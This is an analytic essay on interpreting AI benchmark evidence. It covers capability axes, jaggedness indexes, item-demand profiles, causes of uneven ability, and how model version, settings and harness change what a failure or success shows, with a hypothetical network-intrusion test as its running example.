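The objection to all these models is that their axes can be arbitrary. We could instead describe the candidate with a perception of 0 and a technical skill of 3 by the sum of its abilities, 3, and the difference between them, also 3. The network diagram item had loadings of 0.5 on each of the old abilities, which gives 1.5. Loadings of 0.5 on the sum and 0 on the difference also give 1.5. We can convert every other item in the same way, so the two descriptions make identical predictions and no amount of test data can distinguish them, even though only the first includes a weakness in perception.

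To measure how serious this is, Arda and colleagues trained a model with hundreds of unnamed abilities several times on the same data. The correlation between abilities with the same number in different runs averaged about zero. Rotating the axes to match as well as possible raised it to between 0.10 and 0.43, so rotation explained only part of the mismatch. With their 100 named skills, the correlation was 0.96.

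Naming the skills in advance therefore solves the problem of stability, but the unnamed abilities predicted results on new questions slightly better, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.72. The names also have to be right, because an axis can be stable and still have the wrong label. Arda and colleagues had a language model list the skills that each question needs, and human checkers agreed with 84% of a sample. The label "fluid intelligence" in the four-axis model could also be wrong, since the model's makers chose it themselves for a group of puzzle benchmarks.

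For the sceptic's argument, this means a capability profile is easier to trust when its axes are sets of tasks that anyone can inspect. A statement that a model counts objects in photographs correctly 20% of the time doesn't depend on how a statistical procedure rotated its axes, the way a claim about the model's general perceptual ability might.

### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why one dimension accounts for so much of the variation in scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability makes models better or worse at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can improve models only by raising it. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one individually. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

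Psychologists have had the same argument about people for over a century. Krakauer distinguishes the fact that test scores correlate, which few dispute, from the theory that a single mental capacity causes the correlation. Critics of that theory have shown that many small overlapping processes, or abilities that help each other develop, would produce the same correlations.

The history of AI offers examples of both worlds. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict web text were beating specialised programs at one language task after another. It is hard to tell from benchmark scores which world we are in now, because they would look much the same in both. Epoch AI sees the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its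 models exceptional at advanced maths. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if every improvement carried over to everything else, though they might do that even in a deep world.

A better test would be a benchmark unlike anything in the models' training. If scores on it followed general capability, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks qualify.

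The third premise is true in the deep world, where the sceptic is right that a failure at counting should lower our opinion of a model's hacking ability. But a deep ability strong enough for Zero Energy should also have improved counting, and GPT-6 Astra still fails at most counting tasks. This combination is easier to explain if abilities are at least partly separate. In a contingent world, the counting failure mainly shows that developers have not yet put enough work into counting. The cyber gain is then equally weak evidence about other abilities, and benchmarks stay correlated only as long as developers keep improving everything at once. If a company trained a model mainly to break into networks, those correlations could be a poor guide to that model, even if they described earlier models well.

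## Measuring how uneven a model is

If abilities are at least partly separate, the same model can break into a hardened network but miscount the boxes in a photograph. Researchers call such a model jagged, though they use the word in several ways. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists, among other uses, AI help that improves people's work on some tasks and worsens it on others, larger models that do worse on certain benchmarks, and accuracy that falls when a model reasons for longer. Here, jaggedness means how much a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from people's.

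The definition compares models with people because people are uneven too. Most adults find it easier to recognise a friend's face than to multiply two four-digit numbers, so a model with the same pattern isn't jagged, but a model that multiplies perfectly and confuses faces is. A model that is worse than people by the same amount on every task isn't jagged either.

### An index of jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind proposal from January, set out how to turn this definition into a number. The tester first chooses some tasks and finds the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of human scores on each. The model's score *x* then becomes a z-score, which is the number of human standard deviations by which it beats or misses the human mean. A pocket calculator would get an enormous z-score for arithmetic,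 so the tester clips extreme values at a limit *C*, for example 3. The index, *J*, is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores:

$$z_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right), \qquad J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar{z})^2}$$

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two older Google models and two tests, the American school maths competition AIME and the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles.

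| | Human mean (SD) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, out of 15 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 14.25, z = 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8) | 41%, z = −1.02 | 75%, z = 0.47 |
| Mean z-score | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the z-scores. The newer model is better at both tasks, and it is less jagged because it improved more on its weaker task.

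Few people would score exactly 0 on this index. If two abilities follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5 among people, about 7% of people are at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro is here, and about 0.3% are at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The index fell partly because the tests have maximum scores. Full marks would have raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score by only 0.51 in maths but by 2.59 on the puzzles. Even a model that got everything right would have an index of 0.47, because full marks in maths are further above the human mean than full marks on the puzzles.

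The index also depends on which people the models are compared with. Morris and colleagues compare the maths scores with those of people who sit AIME, but the puzzle scores with those of people in general. People who sit AIME are good at maths, and the paper treats them as experts. Most adults would probably score close to zero on AIME, so compared with them, both models would reach the limit of 3 in maths. The indexes would then be 2.01 and 1.26.

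### Changing the tasks

The choice of tasks can even reverse the trend. The last two rows of this table each add an invented third task on which both models get the same extreme result.

| Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and puzzles | 1.50 | 0.91 | −0.60 |
| A second maths test with the same z-scores as the first | 1.42 | 0.86 | −0.56 |
| A trivia test, both models at 3 | 1.71 | 1.07 | −0.64 |
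| A counting test, both models at −3 | 2.05 | 2.19 | +0.14 |

If an older and a newer model are both very bad at counting, the newer one is more jagged, because its other abilities have improved and its counting has not. A developer who wanted to report falling jaggedness could leave out counting tests, and a critic who wanted to report rising jaggedness could add three more.

Morris and colleagues suggest drawing the tasks from a list of cognitive abilities, a list of practical skills or records of what people use AI for. Lists of cognitive abilities have only ten to twenty headings, but it is unclear how they relate to useful work. Lists of skills can have about 14,000 entries. Records of use change as the economy does. Any of these would be better than choosing tasks after seeing the results, but they would give different indexes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) keeps the whole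 profile, comparing a system with the median person on each of ten faculties, so readers can at least see where the system is weak.

A single index also can't show whether a model is dangerous. Morris and colleagues hypothesise that a very jagged model may need human help to carry out a complex attack, because such attacks rarely depend on one narrow skill. That gives the sceptic some support, but GPT-6 Astra needed no human help on Zero Energy, despite counting poorly.

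### Benchmarked and perceived jaggedness

Morris and colleagues also distinguish benchmarked jaggedness, which testers measure, from perceived jaggedness, which users experience. The two can differ because users don't know how to get the performance testers got, in which case the developer should improve the product or the instructions. They can also differ because the benchmark leaves out the kinds of things users ask, and then the testers should change the benchmark.

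Users also disagree with each other. The business school professor Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Anthropic's strongest public model, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) that its jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That description would not match the experience of someone whose free chatbot has just recommended walking to the car wash. Both can be right about what they saw, since Mollick is an expert user who had tried the model "quite a bit".

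Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers an economic explanation of why users may have a worse experience than benchmarks suggest. Imagine a bridge whose pylons are the questions that a model can answer correctly. Between pylons the model has to guess from the nearest ones, and long spans sag. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

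$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}$$

An average span of 5 metres would mislead a user who can tolerate spans of up to 6, because questions are more likely to fall in long spans than in short ones. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In the full model, the pylons are scattered at random and the expected error grows with the length of the span. A user's question then falls, on average, in a span twice the mean length, and the expected error is twice what one would get by counting every span once.

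Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is safer, but the user still spends 80% of the walk on the long spans. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while average scores improve. Users benefit more if they can see the pylons, since they can then rely on the model for the short spans and avoid the long ones. Otherwise they have to learn by experience where the model is reliable, which Gans shows can be slow, especially if tasks differ in many ways at once.

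Both results rest on assumptions that may not hold. The gap between benchmark and experience appears only if the benchmark counts each span once. If testers drew their questions at random from what users ask, they would also get 6.8 metres. The finding that unevenness lasts depends on new pylons falling in the same pattern as the old ones, but developers can target known weaknesses. Adding one pylon in the middle of each 8-metre span would lower the experienced average to 3.6 metres. Doubling the pylons would lower it to 3.4 metres, but would take twice as many new ones.

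### Scoring what each item demands

The jaggedness index compares whole tasks, but a task can mix several abilities. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rate each item's demands on 18 dimensions. Eleven are broad abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the item is, which helps to detect memorised answers, and its volume. For instance, ten easy additions scored as a single item have a high volume, although none of them needs much arithmetic.

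Each dimension has a written rubric with levels from 0, meaning the item doesn't require that dimension, to 5 and above. In one psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. This item might rate a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, after a check showed that its ratings agreed with people's.

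To build a model's profile, the researchers plot its success rate against the demand level on each dimension. A model might pass nearly all items at level 1 for logical reasoning, most at level 3 and few at level 5. Its ability on that dimension is the level at which its success rate falls to 50%. If a model's abilities on four dimensions are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the profile predicts that the model will fail because the item demands level 4 on the second dimension and the model's ability there is only 2.

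The ADeLe Team, named after the set of rated items, points out that a statistical search for abilities will miss any that all current models have or all lack, because these can't explain differences between the models. A rubric written in advance avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which models are in the data. The team also used the ratings to check whether 14 benchmarks test what their makers say they test. On the team's measure of agreement, the best benchmark scored 40% and nine scored 0%.

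Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 models, using the demand levels as input. The average AUC was 0.82 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 on tasks the predictor had not seen. The predictor for GPT-4o did best, at 0.88 and 0.85. The small drop on unfamiliar tasks is impressive because mistakes usually become unpredictable there. But all 15 models are now old, and the items were text questions, so the result may not carry over to agents on long tasks.

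The rubrics also describe what an item seems to demand from a human point of view, and a model that solves the item another way may not need the same abilities. The accurate predictions suggest that the rubrics are still useful despite this, at least for text.

### Profiles for the workplace

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) applied similar rubrics to newer models, though not the strongest ones. They rated 19,535 benchmark items and estimated eight abilities for six models from Google and OpenAI. All six models had similar profiles, strong on knowledge and language and weak on planning and on reasoning about objects.

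| Ability | Average accuracy on items that need it | Estimated ability (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts and meanings) | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Action planning and simulation | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 45.8% | 0.29 |

The accuracies are similar even though the estimated abilities are far apart. Nearly every item needs several abilities, so the accuracy for one ability also reflects the others, and a statistical model has to separate them. Prunty and colleagues chose a formula in which the weakest ability relative to an item's demands counts most. The formula recovered known ability profiles well from simulated answers, but the same formula had generated those answers. The estimates for the three weakest abilities were the hardest to separate from the rest.

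A profile like this does not yet measure jaggedness. Prunty and colleagues warn that level 4 on one ability isn't necessarily as demanding as level 4 on another, so people who answered the same items might also score low on object permanence. Researchers would have to test people to find out.

In the second half of the study, 410 employees identified their five most important work activities. For each activity, they chose the five abilities that a "robot helper" would need most and divided 100 points among those abilities. Planning, one of the models' weaker abilities, was among the most important for nearly every activity. The researchers then averaged each model's ability scores, weighted by importance, to score its suitability for each activity. This suitability score ranks candidates for a trial and is not a probability of success.

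The study included no ratings of the demands of breaking into a network, but the same method could test the sceptic's fifth premise by showing which steps of an attack need the ability that failed, and at what level.

### Why models are uneven

A common explanation is that models improve fastest where computers can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt many problems and strengthen whatever led to success, which is easiest in maths and programming. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the non-profit METR's tests to longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Models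 also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the acceleration it finds may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

Counting doesn't fit this explanation, because models still miscount the boxes in a photograph even though the answer is easy to check. Checkable answers may be necessary for fast progress, but developers also have to train models on the problem. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, treat training as a limited resource divided among many capabilities and prove that if the allocation stays concentrated, the gains must be uneven. Their theory predicts that scaling up with the same narrow training goal won't necessarily help, but that adding a separate goal for a neglected ability should.

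*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) studied a related effect in networks small enough to check thoroughly. The networks received boards with numbers in five slots and learned to predict what kind of board would come next, which depended only on the total in the first slot and on earlier boards. A simple classifier could read the first slot's total from a trained network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but the other totals only 5–10% of the time, so the networks had mostly learned what the goal required. Their average error was tiny, but on some specially built sequences they were about as wrong as if they had confused the game's two sets of odds. Giving them the exact totals reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. Tsiokos leaves open whether large models behave the same way.

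Uneven training data is a second possible cause. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave models the same kind of algebra problem in words and in pictures of balanced scales. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 90% in words and 69% in pictures, so it could do much of the algebra but had trouble with the pictures. The researchers suspect a limit in the models' architecture, though they also mention a shortage of visual training data. In their later results, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% of both, which counts against a fixed limit.

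*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) connects the training data to a third cause, missing faculties. Text records what people did but rarely how they noticed a mistake or decided to change their approach, so models get little training in monitoring their own work (metacognition). The researchers asked three leading models of late 2025 to build an app for practising checkmates in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but often included impossible chess positions. In a longer session, Anthropic's coding agent kept repeating the failed approach despite feedback, although it had loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions.

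This example doesn't establish the cause. A model might fail to check its work because it lacks the faculty or because nobody rewarded it for checking. Mineault and colleagues also classified the 37 benchmarks in three companies' launch reports and found that few tested flexibility, social reasoning or similar faculties. That finding shows more directly that these faculties are neglected in testing than that training data for them is lacking. EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience, provides better evidence of a missing faculty. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, reported in July 2026 that models seemed to struggle to learn this way.

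### Are models becoming less uneven?

Results from Galatzer-Levy and colleagues allow a rough answer for some abilities. The researchers first tested older models on parts of a standard human intelligence test, which has an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. GPT-4o scored 141 for verbal comprehension, 150 for working memory and 58 for perceptual reasoning. With a limit of 3, GPT-4o's jaggedness index is 2.67, close to the maximum of 2.83 for three tasks.

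They then wrote harder tests and gave them to six versions of Gemini. Some of the results were:

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 95.7% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Algebra in words | 46.2% | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Algebra in pictures | 30.8% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Reversing a list of numbers | 38.9% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 28.9% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
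| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 53.1% | 63.3% | 79.6% |

Across all nine tests, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 19 percentage points for the oldest version to 8 for the newest. Unevenness therefore fell, but jaggedness did not necessarily fall, because these tests have no human baseline. Saturation explains part of the drop, since the newest version scored 100% on four tests and could not score higher on them.

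On the Rasch scale, which has no upper limit, one gap, between vocabulary and spotting what is missing, grew from about 3.0 units to 3.9, even though it shrank by more than half in percentage points. This increase depends on a few answers, since the newest version made one vocabulary mistake and the oldest made eight. Still, the same results can show the gap growing or shrinking, depending on the scale.

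Prunty and colleagues found that the newer Gemini models in their study gained most in planning and cognitive control, and little in knowledge and language, where all six models were already strong. Those gains made the profiles more even, although reasoning about objects remained weak. METR's results suggest that the gap between models' ability to do checkable work and their ability to do work that needs judgement may be widening, if the first is growing exponentially and the second isn't keeping up. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses.

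## Which system failed

The sceptic's fourth premise is that the system that failed is the one researchers measured. We hardly ever need to check this with people, but we do with AI models, because one product name can cover several models and one model can run in several ways. For example, someone who had tried only the oldest Gemini model in Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' tests could truthfully report that Gemini was bad at algebra in pictures, but would be wrong about the newest one.

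A failure can lose nearly all its value as evidence if it may have come from a different model. In the worked example with 5% lapses, one failure on the easy item favoured "weak" by 2.9 to 1. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a clip shows the model in question, and that it otherwise shows another model that fails the item 30% of the time. The failure then favours "weak" by 1.04 to 1. With a 50% chance, it favours "weak" by 1.3 to 1. These figures assume that the other model's failures are no evidence about the first model's ability, which is too strong an assumption if the same company trained both.

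### Four ways the systems can differ

The user may have an older model. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) put the new model 4 points higher on its general index. Products also lag behind announcements. TechRadar's *GPT-6 just exposed something confusing about ChatGPT* pointed out that when GPT-6 first reached ChatGPT in September, it was not available in the ordinary Chat mode, so anyone using that mode had an earlier model. Clips of older models circulate for even longer. The voice mode that Karpathy described in April is out of date because OpenAI has since put a new generation of voice models into ChatGPT.

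Someone using an up-to-date product may still have a cheaper model of the same generation. GPT-6 comes in three versions, Astra, Sol and Luna. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes Sol and Luna as less capable than Astra. Luna costs developers $0.10 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and Astra costs about a hundred times as much. ChatGPT's free users have had Luna since 7 October, and its paying users have had Sol, according to *一觉醒来，面向12亿用户GPT-6直接免费，OpenAI成“豆包”了* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

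Many users don't know about these versions. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* argued in August that people assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT", although free users no longer had access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. The free model at the time, GPT-5.6 Luna, was weaker than the model in the news, though OpenAI correctly objected that it was better than the one it replaced.

People can use the same model with different settings. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a slider that lets paying users choose how much reasoning goes into an answer, and a Think button for free users. Free users who don't press the button get a quicker answer with less reasoning. OpenAI also tuned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chats and kept a different version in its coding agent, Codex, so even a model's full name may not identify which version a user has.

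Finally, a company may keep a capability from most of its customers. In July, Axios reported that only a small number of trusted organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos, the more powerful sibling of Fable. With GPT-6 Astra, the barrier is the safeguards. OpenAI planned to offer the model to all paying ChatGPT subscribers within days of its release, but the AI Security Institute ran Zero Energy with the cyber safeguards off. If Astra refuses a subscriber's request to attack a network, the refusal reflects the safeguards and doesn't show whether the model could carry out the attack.

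These differences often occur together. In mid-September, for example, a free user of Chat got a previous-generation model that was the smallest in its family, had safeguards on, and used extra reasoning only when the user asked for it.

### How much settings change a score

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested one of its models at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. Higher effort raised its score on MathArena Apex 2025, a set of very hard competition problems, from 25.3% to 65.6%, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). If all the problems were equally difficult, that would be a gain of about 1.7 units on the Rasch scale, more than half the distance between the strong and the weak candidate. Extra effort made little difference on benchmarks the model had already saturated.

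Extra reasoning effort usually helps, but how much depends on the model. *PetriBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about systems that change step by step, found consistent gains that shrank at higher effort levels. It also found that similarly named effort settings could produce very different amounts of reasoning across model families. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs. Using roughly four times as much reasoning quadrupled the cost but left its agreement with the reference grades at 84%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B improved from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting.

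More reasoning would not necessarily have prevented a particular mistake. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) explains that developers create effort levels largely by rewarding longer or shorter reasoning in training, which does not guarantee that a higher level does better on every task.

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the program around the model that supplies its tools, manages what it reads and determines when the agent stops. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own, Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports these figures and notes that papers often present a difference of 2 to 4 points between models as a meaningful advance.

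Some harness effects are faults in the test setup. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A harness that suits one model may also hinder another. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models on scientific work in both Claude Code and Codex, and neither harness was consistently better. One of them, the model Seed2.1 Pro, did better with Codex in biology and chemistry but with Claude Code in physics.

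The choice of model still matters more on average than the choice of harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses across many benchmarks. However, the comparison gives each harness a single average effect, so a harness that helps some models and hinders others can look neutral. Stronger models may also depend less on their harness. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with different harnesses, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, though it covers fewer harnesses for the Opus models.

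### Scholars make the same slip

Academic papers often draw conclusions about AI from tests of models that were already behind the frontier. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database of research papers for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They screened 112,303 records and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task, for example in medicine, law or education. A language model sorted the records, and the researchers checked its judgements against a sample they had coded by hand.

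The median gap between the strongest model tested in each paper and the best model publicly available at the time of testing was 10.45 points on the ECI, Epoch AI's scale of general capability.

The size of this gap depends heavily on a guess about test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with analysable full text stated when the tests took place. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median gap to 14.84 points, while assuming a year's delay lowered it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the scale, the median gap was 3.52 points. This figure doesn't rely on guessed dates, but these papers may not be typical, since medical papers, for instance, state the date far more often than coding papers.

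The ECI formula shows what such gaps mean in practice. Suppose the model in a paper scores 50% on a benchmark.

| Benchmark's slope | Score of a model 3.52 points stronger | Score of a model 10.45 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08, as for WeirdML | 57% | 70% |
| 0.21, as for ARC-AGI | 68% | 90% |

Gringras and Salahshoor compare the 10.45 points with the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Even a small gap can matter on a particular task. Lee put GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 and GPT-6 Astra at 166, but Sol failed Zero Energy every time and Astra always succeeded.

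The gap grew by about 4 points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model in new papers was still GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. In 4,014 papers, the researchers had tested a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family and period was available, and the median difference between the two was 12.63 points. This figure is fragile because in nearly two-thirds of those papers the comparison is between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Correcting GPT-4's release date by one day cuts the median to 8.54.

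Papers also leave out the settings. Among those that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of the available full texts disclosed whether reasoning was on. To illustrate how such differences might add up, Gringras and Salahshoor start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and remove one advantage at a time until the score falls to 9.9%. This drop doesn't measure the effect of settings, because the three steps based on direct measurements also switch to an older model and the other six are estimates.

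An estimated 52.5% of abstracts, give or take about 5 percentage points, draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor give the invented example of a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and is reported under the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads only the headline can't know which system failed.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not find that papers reporting failures use older models than papers reporting successes, though they had predicted it. After they adjusted for field and year, papers with negative conclusions were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, a difference small enough to be chance. The slip therefore isn't limited to sceptics, and favourable conclusions about old models spread in the same way.

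Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments with newer models. They write that a finding isn't false just because the model tested was far from the frontier. A paper on an obsolete model may have found a weakness that the best models still have. A large gap between the tested model and the best ones is a reason to run the test again, but it doesn't predict the result.

### The case for judging the ordinary product

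The sceptic can reply that most people will never use the strongest model at its highest setting. OpenAI counted a billion weekly ChatGPT users in August, and the analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), puts the share who don't pay at 90% or more. A stronger model doesn't help someone who gets bad advice from a free chatbot, and the free product's failures are much better evidence of what these users will experience than a laboratory's score is.

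Evans is also suspicious of OpenAI's phrase "capability gap", meaning the difference between what models can do and what people do with them. To Evans, it sounds like a way to avoid admitting that the company lacks a clear product-market fit. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company has an interest in blaming disappointing results on how people use its product. But the suspicion is about how useful the product is to ordinary customers, and a model could disappoint most of them and still be good at breaking into networks.

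A score from a laboratory's best configuration may also overstate the performance of the product it sells. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that developers' own scores are consistently higher than the best results with open-source harnesses, by 2–4% for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation. The survey attributes the difference to choices about prompts, computing and how to select among candidate answers, not to better models. Customers who don't make the same choices will get worse performance. If a developer tries several configurations and publishes only the highest score, luck inflates the figure further.

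The reply is much weaker when the question is how dangerous a model is. An attacker will look for the best model and settings available, so the free chatbot's mistakes are a poor guide to what they could do. A test with the safeguards off is more relevant, but to do what the model did in that test, an attacker would have to get around the safeguards or find a similar model without them.

### Which claims the evidence can support

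| Evidence | What it can support | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The free product fails | Its users can expect some failures of this kind | The strongest model fails too |
| The strongest model fails at ordinary settings | Paying for a better model does not reliably solve the problem | More reasoning or better tools would not help |
| The strongest model fails with high effort and good tools | The best available system has this weakness | The weakness affects other tasks |
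| A laboratory's best configuration succeeds | Someone with the same setup could do it | Ordinary customers will get the same result |
| A model succeeds with its safeguards off | The model has the capability | The public can use it |

Models usually perform better with better settings, so a failure is most informative when the settings were the best available, and a success is most informative when they were poor. The car wash answer is therefore weak evidence about Zero Energy, because it came from earlier chatbots in ordinary use. The counting results are harder to dismiss because *HumanSightBench* tested GPT-6 Astra itself. The sceptic can cite its repeated failures instead of the clip. The fourth premise is close to true in this case, although the settings may have differed from the institute's.

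## Error rates, repeated attempts and long tasks

The fifth premise combines two claims, that one failure shows a lasting weakness and that this weakness would also cause failures on harder tasks. Either could be false, since a model may fail a question once and then get it right a hundred times, and a lasting weakness may be irrelevant to the harder task. Both claims depend on how often the model fails, which is hard to estimate from a single answer.

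### One answer out of many

A language model can give different answers to the same question. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different choice early on can lead to a different conclusion. In Wunderlich's car wash test, 15 of the 53 models gave the correct answer, "drive", in some of their ten repeats and a wrong answer in others, so a screenshot of a single answer could have made any of those 15 look capable or incapable of answering the question.

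Repeated trials give a range for the failure rate. The standard exact method includes every rate that would not make the observed number of failures surprising. There is only a 2.5% chance of getting at least that many failures if the true rate is at the lower limit, or at most that many if it is at the upper limit.

| Failures | Trials | 95% range for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
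| 1 | 10 | 0.3% to 44.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 8.2% to 12.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 69.2% to 100% |

After one failure in one trial, almost any failure rate is still possible. Ten failures in ten trials, the result for 33 of Wunderlich's models, show that the model usually fails that question. If a model answers correctly in all *n* trials, its failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, so it takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that a model fails less than 1% of the time.

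These ranges apply only to the exact wording and settings of the trials. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car wash question, the three sets of instructions give ranges of 0% to 17%, 46% to 88% and 83% to 100%. The first range doesn't overlap with the other two, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

Jo and Wilson studied rewording in seven small open models. They used eight tasks, some as simple as saying which of two words has more letters, and phrased the questions in several ways. They found that relying on a single phrasing can lead to different or even conflicting conclusions about a model's accuracy. They propose testing many phrasings and treating all the answers to one question as a cluster instead of as separate pieces of evidence.

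The same idea applies to a single question. Suppose a tester tries ten phrasings 20 times each. If half the variation in the answers comes from the phrasing, the 200 answers give only about as much information as 19 independent ones. Adding phrasings would help far more than adding repeats. Even then, the phrasings testers invent may differ from the ones people use, and Jo and Wilson accept that nobody knows the true mix of phrasings.

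### Why there is always another clip

Suppose ChatGPT's billion weekly users ask 100 million easy questions a day, and one in ten users who get a silly answer posts it.

| Failure rate | Silly answers a day | Posts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 1 |

Someone who sees one new clip a day can't tell which row applies, even though the model in the last row is ten thousand times as reliable as the one in the first. If the number of users doubles while the failure rate halves, the supply of clips stays the same.

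A clip is still useful for suggesting what to test. Wunderlich started from a viral failure, measured how often each model repeated it, and found that most of them failed consistently. But the question was chosen because it had already fooled chatbots, so the results don't show how often the same models fail easy questions in general.

Selective reporting can also make a model look better than it is. A model that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 tries will solve it about ten times in 10,000, and an announcement may mention only those ten successes. For some purposes one success is enough, such as when anyone can check the solution.

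### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task has *n* steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p*. If the steps are independent, the chance that the first two both succeed is *p* × *p*, and each further step multiplies the result by *p* again:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps succeed}) = p^{\,n}$$

With 50 steps at 99% each, the chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
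|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |

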